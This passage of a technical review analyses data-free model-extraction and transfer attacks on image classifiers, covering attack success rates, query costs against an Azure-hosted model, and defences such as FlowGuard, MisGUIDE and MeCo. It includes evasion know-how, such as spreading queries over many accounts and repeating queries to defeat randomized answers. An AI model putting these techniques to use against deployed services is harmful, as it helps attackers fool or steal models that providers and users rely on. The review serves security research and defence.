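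The gap on MNIST is in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues reported 87.89% for untargeted PGD with 20,000 hard labels and pixel changes of up to 32/255. Pei and colleagues got 39.19% with the same number of queries and a limit more than twice as large, though on MNIST they also replaced the original small networks with ResNets.

The reruns show that the 99.41% is hard to reproduce with other code and settings. They don't prove the original result wrong. They also don't show how well the attack can perform at its best, because both come from groups presenting rival attacks, who had little reason to tune this one carefully. Other researchers have compared fewer attacks of this kind than they could have. For example, Beetham and colleagues left this one out of their transfer tests because it was designed to produce adversarial examples, whereas they wanted an accurate copy of the target.

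A fairly small experiment could settle most of the dispute. Someone could run the original code against one ResNet-34, count every image sent to it, and repeat the attack several times with pixel changes of up to 8/255. Replacing only the ResNet-18 with the pair of substitutes would show how much the architecture matters.

Reruns can also give higher figures than the original. Zhou and colleagues reported 29.10% for DaST's untargeted PGD attack on a VGG-16, using a ResNet-50 as the substitute. In *DST*, the same attack on a VGG-16 reached 56.25% with a ResNet-34 as the substitute.

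### Choosing the substitute's architecture

An attacker doesn't know the target's architecture, so they have to guess which network to use as the substitute. Using soft labels, Zhou and colleagues tried three substitutes against a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | VGG-13 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | 6.87% | 17.97% | 39.63% |
| BIM, untargeted | 93.13% | 31.70% | 59.71% |
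| PGD, untargeted | 56.14% | 10.04% | 29.10% |
| BIM, targeted | 62.23% | 8.00% | 20.22% |
| PGD, targeted | 41.48% | 3.72% | 14.09% |

The VGG-13 is a slightly shallower version of the target, and it gives by far the best BIM and PGD attacks. The size of the changes to the images doesn't explain this, since the average untargeted BIM change was 1.18 with the VGG-13 and 1.54 with the ResNet-18, which did much worse. The VGG-13's gradients may be closer to the target's, but that alone makes it hard to explain why its untargeted FGSM attack is the worst of the three, especially as its targeted FGSM attack is the best, at 18.27%. DaST's training on CIFAR-10 is unstable, so luck may account for part of the difference.

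Zhou and colleagues' real-data baseline was a ResNet-50, whose BIM attack succeeded 59.18% of the time. They didn't also train a VGG-13 on the same photographs. If it had also reached about 93%, the similarity between the two VGG networks, rather than DaST, would explain most of the result.

On MNIST, untargeted BIM succeeded least often when the substitute had the same number of convolutional layers as the target. Zhou and colleagues attacked a four-layer target using substitutes with three, four and five layers, and the success rates were 94.86%, 92.47% and 96.36%, respectively.

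*DST* compares more networks. The next table shows untargeted PGD success against a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 that returned soft labels. The DDG+AST attack, from *Delving into Data*, requires the generator's noise to be recoverable from its images.

| Attack | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaST | 23.48% | 45.83% | 34.87% | 49.36% | 43.20% |
| MAZE | 36.88% | 29.42% | 38.47% | 52.99% | 50.35% |
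| DDG+AST | 36.02% | 52.30% | 47.21% | 50.30% | 49.46% |

The choice of substitute changes the success rate by 16 to 26 points, more than the choice of attack usually does. The ResNet-18, which matches the target, is never the best substitute. A ResNet-34 is the safest choice here, but an attacker couldn't know this without testing several substitutes on the target.

A substitute's architecture matters only once the substitute has learned something. When Shi and colleagues ran DFME with hard labels and five different substitutes, CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed between 10.21% and 10.96%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

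### Dynamic Substitute Training

The attack in *DST*, short for Dynamic Substitute Training, removes part of this guesswork by letting training decide which parts of the substitute to use. It starts from a ResNet, which is made of residual blocks. Each block takes features $f$ and returns $f + F(f)$, so the network still works if the attacker drops $F$. DST adds a gate to each block:

$$f \leftarrow f + a\,F(f), \qquad a = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } W P(f) + b > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

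Here $P(f)$ averages each feature over the whole image, and the gate learns the weights $W$ and $b$. During training, a clipped linear function replaces the step from 0 to 1, which gives the gate a gradient to learn from.

DST also changes the disagreement loss. For a batch of $B$ images, it records the distance between the target's outputs for every pair of images in a $B \times B$ matrix $A^T$, and does the same for the substitute in $A^S$. The loss is then

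$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{B} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x_j)\,\|\,S(x_j)\big) + \operatorname{MSE}(A^T, A^S),$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the two matrices. Suppose the target's probabilities for "cat" are 0.9 and 0.6 on two images in a two-class task, and the substitute's are 0.8 and 0.7. The distances are about 0.42 and 0.14, so the second term pushes the substitute to separate the two images more. If the outputs already match on every image, the distances match too. The second term therefore adds no new information about the target and only changes which errors count most. The generator trains to raise the same loss, but the paper doesn't explain how it handles the target's missing gradient.

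With only the KL term, untargeted PGD succeeded 21.36% of the time against a CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 with soft labels. Adding the distance term raised this to 24.81%, and adding the gates as well raised it to 31.39%. The gates also made the starting network matter less in the results for a CIFAR-100 VGG-19.

| Substitute | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without gates | 12.49% | 23.55% | 29.65% | 19.34% |
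| With gates | 30.43% | 34.03% | 33.50% | 35.09% |

The gap between the best and worst networks shrinks from 17 points to less than 5. This would help an attacker who can't test several substitutes more than the gain over earlier attacks, which is small. DST led those attacks by 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.1 on CIFAR-100, even when they could use the best of five fixed networks.

The paper's explanation is that the gates help by finding a structure suited to each target, but they might also help just by making the network smaller. Against an AlexNet trained on MNIST, the gates skipped a reported 92.1% of a ResNet-101, which leaves a very shallow network. A comparison with a fixed network of the same depth would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include one. It is also unclear what the skip rates measure. The paper says they are percentages of blocks, but a ResNet-18 has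 eight residual blocks and every rate reported for it is a multiple of 1/18, so they may be percentages of layers.

### Stronger ways to use the same substitute

The adversarial examples in papers on data-free attacks mostly come from three old methods, FGSM, BIM and PGD. How well the examples transfer depends on the attack method as well as on the substitute. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer-based attacks and tested many of them under the same settings. They changed each pixel of 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs by up to 16/255 and tested the results on four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences.

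In most of these tests, their substitute was an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on real images. The table shows how often untargeted attacks succeeded on that network and on two others.

| Attack method | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| BIM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| BIM with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

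BIM nearly always fools the network it uses, but it transfers worse than the one-step FGSM. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, as the repeated steps exploit details that only this network has. Momentum reduces the problem by combining the current gradient with earlier ones:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu\,g_k + \frac{\nabla_x c(S,x_k,y)}{\|\nabla_x c(S,x_k,y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{k+1})\big),$$

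where $\mu$ sets how much the earlier gradients count. MEF looks for changes that still work after small further disturbances, and OPS combines gradients from many transformed and slightly perturbed copies of the image. Both take more computation, but none of it involves the target. With the same substitute and the same limit on changes, success on the VGG-16 rises from 36.5% to 98.8%.

A low success rate in a data-free paper may be due as much to PGD as to the substitute, and a real attacker would probably do better. Small differences between substitutes could also disappear or reverse with a stronger attack method.

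Comparing FGSM with the iterative methods can still show how closely a substitute's boundaries follow the target's. If they follow closely, extra steps should help on the target too. In most of the CIFAR-10 tests they do, and BIM and PGD clearly beat FGSM. But in the Tiny-ImageNet test by Yang and colleagues, DisGUIDE's untargeted success was 62.77% with FGSM and only 39.35% with PGD. This looks much more like the overfitting in the benchmark, and suggests that DisGUIDE's substitutes resemble the target only loosely.

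### Missing controls

Mahmood and colleagues emphasise that success rates are comparable only if the attackers work under the same limits, but these papers often use different limits. In their main results, Pei and colleagues allow changes of up to 32/255 for colour images, which is about an eighth of the full brightness range and often visible. Zhou and colleagues give the average length of their changes, but neither *DST* nor the KOEnsAttack paper states the limit per pixel for its main tests.

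Testing the target on images with random noise of the same size would take little effort and make the untargeted results much easier to interpret. If noise fools the target on 50% of images, an attack that succeeds 60% of the time has achieved little. None of the main comparisons by Zhou, Zhang, Pei or Yang and their colleagues includes this control. The near-chance substitutes in the reruns provide a rough baseline instead, which is around 50% on Fashion-MNIST.

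The second control is an ordinary classifier trained for the same task without the target's answers. It breaks the data-free rule, but it shows how much of the success comes from copying this particular target and how much from features that most classifiers share. Zhou and colleagues used such a classifier as a baseline on CIFAR-10, and DaST barely beat it. Zhang and colleagues instead compare their attack with Knockoff Nets, which queries the target and reached only 30.68% for untargeted PGD on CIFAR-10 with hard labels. Yang and colleagues include no classifier trained without queries, so their test can't show how much the millions of queries added.

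Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples as image files before testing them, because many services accept only files. Rounding to 256 brightness levels moves each value by at most half a level, which matters little when the attacker may change it by up to eight levels, but JPEG compression can alter an image more.

Even fewer papers report repeated runs. *DST* averages ten tests for each result but doesn't say whether it retrained the substitute each time. The main tables by Zhang, Pei and Yang and their colleagues give single figures with no measure of spread. Sampling error is a smaller problem. The 95% margin on a success rate is at most about one percentage point with 10,000 test images, and about three with the benchmark's 1,000. KOEnsAttack's 2.5-point lead over DisGUIDE on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 is larger than the one-point margin, but only repeated training could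 show whether it also exceeds the usual difference between runs.

Attack success also depends on when training stops, because it can fall as training continues, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' run of DaST. Nguyen and colleagues reported accuracy averaged over each quarter of the query budget, and it would be useful to report attack success the same way.

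## Query costs, tests on a live service, and defences

Researchers measured nearly all these success rates on classifiers they had trained and ran themselves. A company that sells access to a classifier can charge for queries, watch for unusual ones and alter the classifier's answers. The best evidence that the attack is practical comes from tests on Microsoft Azure, a cloud-computing platform, where the reported number of queries fell from 20 million to 9,200 in two years. The main reason for doubt is that the Azure target was a teaching example.

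### Attacks on a tutorial model

Zhou and colleagues deployed the example MNIST classifier from an Azure machine-learning tutorial as a web service on Azure. They didn't know how the classifier worked and saw only its outputs. The classifier was 91.93% accurate on the MNIST test set. They trained one DaST substitute on its soft labels and another on its hard labels, and compared both with a network trained on real digits without querying the service.

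| Attack on the Azure model | Real digits, no queries | DaST, soft labels | DaST, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | 77.96% | 96.83% | 98.21% |
| BIM, untargeted | 66.25% | 96.42% | 98.35% |
| PGD, untargeted | 59.23% | 90.63% | 96.97% |
| BIM, targeted | 19.31% | 50.21% | 71.15% |
| PGD, targeted | 19.31% | 45.66% | 65.91% |

FGSM images made with an ordinary digit classifier, trained without querying the target, fooled the target 77.96% of the time, so an untargeted attack can succeed here without copying the target closely. The targeted results are better evidence that the DaST substitute learned something specific to the target.

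Hard labels did better than soft ones, the reverse of what the same researchers found on their own classifiers. The hard-label substitute was also more accurate, at 90.75% compared with 79.35%. Zhou and colleagues say that the Azure model is so simple that the soft-label substitute, which gets more information about it, overfits. This probably means that the substitute matched the target's probabilities on generated images but did worse on real digits.

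The length of training may matter too. Attack success levelled off after about 2 million queries with soft labels and about 20 million with hard labels, so the hard-label substitute, which did better, was trained on ten times as many answers. When Zhang and colleagues reran DaST on the tutorial model with 10,000 queries for each version, untargeted BIM attacks succeeded 78.91% of the time with soft labels and 74.16% with hard labels.

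Their own attack reached 100% with both kinds of label, using 9,200 queries and a substitute that was 89.11% accurate. They describe the query count as 0.46% of DaST's budget, which is true of the 2 million queries in DaST's soft-label run, but it is only 0.046% of the 20 million in the hard-label run. The true count could be as high as 184,000, because their printed algorithm makes up to 20 times as many queries per epoch as their text describes, but that is still less than 1% of 20 million.

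### What such a simple target can show

An accuracy of 92% is about what logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers, scores on MNIST. If the tutorial model is of this kind, an attacker with precise soft labels doesn't need a generator at all. Each logit is then a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, $v_i = w_i^{\top}x + b_i$, and so

$$\log\frac{t_i}{t_j} = (w_i - w_j)^{\top}x + (b_i - b_j).$$

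The right-hand side has 785 unknowns for each pair of classes, one for each of the 784 pixels and one for the constant. Each query gives one equation for each pair, so the attacker could recover everything that affects the model's answers by solving the linear equations from 785 suitable queries.

The Azure tests show that the attack works through an ordinary web interface and that a convolutional substitute can imitate a model of unknown design. They provide much less evidence about deep networks. They also weren't a test of a company's precautions, since the researchers ran the service themselves and nobody was trying to block the attack.

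Later, *DST* attacked the same example model on Azure, and Pei and colleagues also tested their attack on an Azure service. Zhang, Chen and Lyu report that IDEAL's substitute passed 98% accuracy on an Azure MNIST model after 10,000 queries. They may have deployed a better model than the tutorial one, which is 92% accurate, because a faithful copy of that model would reproduce its mistakes and also score about 92%.

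Attackers with some real images have attacked other companies' services. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) lists successful substitute attacks on classifiers hosted by Google and Amazon, and another attack on the image-recognition company Clarifai. It also distinguishes services like Google's Prediction API, which hosted models that customers trained on their own data, from services like Google Cloud Vision, which offers a ready-made model that Google trained on a large private collection. The Azure tests attacked the first kind. No data-free attack on the second kind seems to have been published. Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, fooled Cloud Vision with about 500 queries, compared with about 20,000 in earlier work, but they used substitute models to save queries rather than to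 avoid the need for data.

### When a substitute pays for itself

An attacker who wants to fool the target with only a few images may not need a substitute. Zhou and colleagues compared DaST with the boundary attack, a decision-based method that starts from an image the target already gets wrong and moves it step by step towards the original. It fooled the Azure model every time, with changes about as large as DaST's, and took 670.54 queries per image on average. If training a substitute takes $Q$ queries, the substitute is cheaper once the attacker wants more than

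$$N = \frac{Q}{670.54}$$

adversarial examples.

| Substitute for the Azure model | Queries | Images needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| DaST, hard labels | 20 million | about 29,800 |
| DaST, soft labels | 2 million | about 2,980 |
| Zhang and colleagues, as reported | 9,200 | about 14 |
| Zhang and colleagues, highest count | 184,000 | about 274 |

Allowing for DaST's failures raises its break-even point only from 29,800 images to about 30,300. The number of queries the direct attack needs per image matters far more. At the 500 that Juuti and colleagues needed on Cloud Vision, a substitute trained with 20 million queries would break even after 40,000 images, but at the earlier figure of 20,000 queries per image, it would break even after only 1,000 images.

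Suppose a service charges $1 per 1,000 images. DaST's 20 million queries would cost $20,000, the 9,200 queries would cost $9.20, and the boundary attack would cost 67 cents per image attacked. At ten queries a second, DaST's queries would take 23 days, and the 9,200 would take about 15 minutes.

The boundary attack sends hundreds of versions of the same picture, which a service could easily notice. Zhou and colleagues argue that the queries DaST uses to train a substitute are harder to trace because each one is a different image.

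But published budgets leave out failed runs and the runs an attacker would need to choose settings such as the learning rate. Five full-length trials of DaST would raise its break-even point to about 149,000 images. Attackers could test settings on a classifier of their own, but they would need data to train one, and the best settings might differ for the target.

Harder tasks take more queries, especially for attacks that use extra queries to estimate gradients. In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave DFME 200 million queries to copy a CIFAR-100 classifier, and the copy reached 58.72% accuracy. A diffusion model can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Using one on CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues reached a 68.79% success rate for untargeted BIM attacks with 10,000 queries and 99.32% with 200,000.

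### Spotting unusual queries

Images generated early in an attack look nothing like the photographs that customers send, so a service can try to detect them. PRADA, a detector from 2019, measures the distances between a customer's images and checks whether those distances follow a normal distribution. For artificial queries, they usually don't. *FDINet* (2023) instead examines how the target's internal features respond to the images, and tries to recognise accounts that are working together.

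*FlowGuard* judges each image separately. Its authors train a normalizing flow, a network that turns images into random noise by a reversible process, on legitimate data. Because the process is reversible, the defender can calculate how likely an image is:

$$\log p(x) = \log q(n) - \int_0^1 \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_i}\,dt.$$

Here $n$ is the noise that corresponds to $x$, and $q$ is the probability density of that noise. The function $f$ describes how the flow moves each point $z$, which has $d$ values, between time 0 and time 1. The integral corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space. FlowGuard blocks the image if the result falls below a threshold.

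FlowGuard was designed for systems that detect intruders in energy networks, but it was tested only on a CIFAR-10 classifier. For each attack, the test mixed 200 generated queries with 200 real photographs. The queries were sent first from one account and then spread over 100.

| Detector and attack | Detected, one account | Detected, 100 accounts | Real photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA, MAZE | 84.0% | 0% | 0% |
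| PRADA, DisGUIDE | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
| FDINet, MAZE | 54.5% | 50.0% | 53.0% |
| FDINet, DisGUIDE | 100% | 100% | 53.0% |
| FlowGuard, MAZE | 96.5% | 96.5% | 17.0% |
| FlowGuard, DisGUIDE | 100% | 100% | 17.0% |

FDINet does no better than guessing against MAZE, since it flags real photographs about as often as generated images. PRADA's collapse is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the test spread only 200 queries over 100 accounts, and two queries per account are too few to compare distances. In a real attack with 20 million queries, 100 accounts would send 200,000 each, and the attacker would need 10 million accounts to stay at two per account.

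Splitting an attack between accounts is an obvious precaution, and *MAZE* suggests it as a way around defences. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic report of large campaigns that used many accounts to copy skills from the company's language models. The same approach would weaken the detector in *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (2025), which compares the images within each account.

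FlowGuard wrongly blocked about one real photograph in six, which would be a serious problem for a business. If 1% of queries came from an attacker using MAZE, about 95% of the blocked queries would come from honest customers.

The test may also have been easy. It used 200 queries, less than a tenth of one training round in MAZE, and the protocol doesn't specify whether the generators had been trained first. An untrained generator produces images that look like noise, which are the easiest to detect.

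Attackers can make their queries look more natural. Thesia and Suthar argue that this makes detectors such as PRADA ineffective against DiMEx, whose images come from a diffusion model. FlowGuard concedes that an attacker could train against its detector and leaves diffusion images to future work. Even photographs from other datasets might evade the detector, because models like FlowGuard's sometimes assign a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs they were trained on.

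### Giving the attacker wrong answers

Blocking a query tells the attacker that the service has noticed it. Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024), in *MisGUIDE*, give misleading answers instead. They use a vision transformer to turn each image into a list of features $h$, then measure how far $h$ lies from the training images of the nearest class:

$$\min_c\;(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}(h-\mu_c),$$

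where $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$ and $\Sigma_c$ describes the spread around it. If the distance is too large, MisGUIDE returns random scores with a probability of about 70% and the true answer otherwise. An older defence, Adaptive Misinformation, alters its answers to all such queries.

| CIFAR-10 | No defence | MisGUIDE | Adaptive Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy made by DFME, soft labels | 88.4% | 22.5% | 14.0% |
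| Copy made by DisGUIDE, soft labels | 94.2% | 24.3% | 13.4% |
| Copy made by DisGUIDE, hard labels | 87.5% | 27.3% | 22.6% |
| Accuracy for honest users | 95.5% | 91.8% | 77.2% |

MisGUIDE also protects hard labels, because a random answer is usually the wrong class. It lowers accuracy for honest users by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 18.3 for Adaptive Misinformation. Both losses could be larger in practice, because the test represented honest users with CIFAR-10 test photographs, which come from the same collection as the training data, whereas real customers send pictures from many cameras and places.

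Gurve and colleagues ran the published attacks almost unchanged, but an attacker who knew about the defence could send each image several times. With soft labels, the attacker could recognise the true answer because it would be identical each time it appeared, while the random ones would differ. Sending each image ten times would give about an 85% chance of seeing the true answer at least twice, but would take ten times as many queries. This approach would fail if the service always gave the same random answer to the same image.

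Other defences alter the probabilities for every user, without trying to identify attackers. Cheng and colleagues tested three of these alongside several defences that change the target model itself. The copies below are all ResNet-18 networks. DFME used soft labels and DFMS-HL used hard labels.

| Defence | DFME, CIFAR-10 | DFMS-HL, CIFAR-10 | DFME, CIFAR-100 | DFMS-HL, CIFAR-100 | Honest users, CIFAR-10 |
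|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.36% | 84.67% | 58.72% | 72.57% | 94.91% |
| Random changes to probabilities | 84.28% | 84.02% | 41.69% | 72.43% | 93.98% |
| Prediction poisoning | 78.06% | 84.06% | 38.72% | 71.83% | 94.58% |
| GRAD | 79.33% | 84.28% | 39.07% | 71.89% | 94.65% |
| MeCo | 51.68% | 76.86% | 29.57% | 59.30% | 94.17% |
| Dynamic Neural Fortresses | 53.91% | 76.51% | 18.03% | 52.98% | 94.34% |
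| MISLEADER | 40.70% | 71.04% | 15.28% | 55.82% | 95.46% |

Prediction poisoning and GRAD alter the returned probabilities in the way that most misdirects the attacker's training. They weaken DFME somewhat but have almost no effect on DFMS-HL, which doesn't use the probabilities.

The last column shows almost no harm to honest users from altered probabilities because it counts only the top class. The test allowed the probabilities to change by a total of 1.0, so the service could report a 55% probability that a picture shows a cat when the target's original output was 95%. A customer who sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer would notice the difference.

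### Training the target to resist copying

The last three defences in the table change the target. *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces MeCo, which adds a small random change to every image before classifying it. A second network learns which changes to make, and the defender trains both networks together so that real images keep their correct classes and nearly the same probabilities.

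MeCo is particularly hard on DFME because it spoils the gradient estimates. If $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are the random errors that the defence adds to the two measured disagreements, the attacker's slope becomes

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\varepsilon u)-\mathcal{L}(x)}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\eta_1-\eta_2}{\varepsilon}.$$

With DFME's step of 0.001, a difference of 0.01 between the errors changes the estimated slope by 10. If the true slope is 2, the estimate could easily have the wrong sign. The attacker could average repeated queries, but cutting the typical error to a tenth would take 100 times as many queries.

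MeCo lowers the copying accuracy of DFMS-HL, which doesn't estimate the target's gradient, by about 8 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 36 for DFME, which does. Most of MeCo's protection therefore seems to depend on the attacker choosing a method that estimates the gradient. Wang, Shen and colleagues argue that MeCo also works against attackers who know about it, because a random function is harder to copy.

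*Dynamic Neural Fortresses* (Luan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the target several exits, which are layers where it can stop and answer. The target is trained to answer ordinary images from its later layers and unusual ones from its early layers, whose answers are less meaningful. Answering early also saves computation on the attacker's queries. *Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction* (2024) trains the target so that changes to its weights affect its answers as much as possible on simulated attack queries and as little as possible on ordinary images.

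MISLEADER replaces the target with three networks of different designs and averages their probabilities. During training, each network $D$ competes with a simulated attacker's copy $S$:

$$\min_D\max_S\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(T(x),D(x))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(S(\tilde{x}),D(\tilde{x}))\big].$$

The first term keeps $D$ close to the original target $T$ on real images $x$. The second rewards $D$ for being hard to copy on altered images $\tilde{x}$, such as cropped or recoloured photographs, which stand in for the attacker's queries. MISLEADER gives honest users slightly better accuracy than the undefended target, probably because averaging several networks usually improves accuracy, but it has to run three networks for each query. Cheng and colleagues leave adaptive attackers for future work.

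### Does a worse copy make the target safer?

Gurve et al. and Cheng et al. judge their defences by the accuracy of the copy. This makes sense if a company fears losing customers to a stolen model, but it is a poor measure of protection against adversarial examples. In tests by Zhang et al., untargeted examples from a DFME copy with 43.9% accuracy still fooled the CIFAR-10 target almost every time. A copy of a model defended by MISLEADER was only slightly less accurate, at 40.70%.

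Measuring attack success would take little extra work, since the researchers already have the copies and the defended targets. Until someone does, it isn't clear that any of these defences stops the attack. Watermarks, which help a company prove that a model was stolen, are even less useful here because the attacker never has to show anyone the substitute.

A company worried mainly about adversarial examples could train the target to resist them directly, as Yuan and colleagues did, though the target would lose some accuracy on ordinary images.

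A simpler option is to make it harder to send many queries. Nguyen and colleagues suggest rate limits, and a service could also make customers' computers solve a small puzzle before each answer. Either would hinder an attack that needs 20 million queries far more than one that needs 9,200.

### How large the targets have been

Most of the targets classify images of 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 pixels into 10 or sometimes 100 classes. The largest targets in strictly data-free tests seem to be Tiny-ImageNet classifiers, which sort images of 64 by 64 pixels into 200 classes. KOEnsAttack, the most successful attack on one of these, rarely made the classifier output the wrong class that the attacker had chosen.

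Commercial classifiers often accept larger images and recognise many more classes than a CIFAR-10 classifier. A standard 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so the cosine between a single-direction gradient estimate and the true gradient would typically fall from 0.018 to about 0.0026. Having more classes also makes it harder to spread the labels evenly. With the 1,000 classes of the full ImageNet task, a batch of 1,024 images with randomly chosen classes would miss more than a third of the classes.
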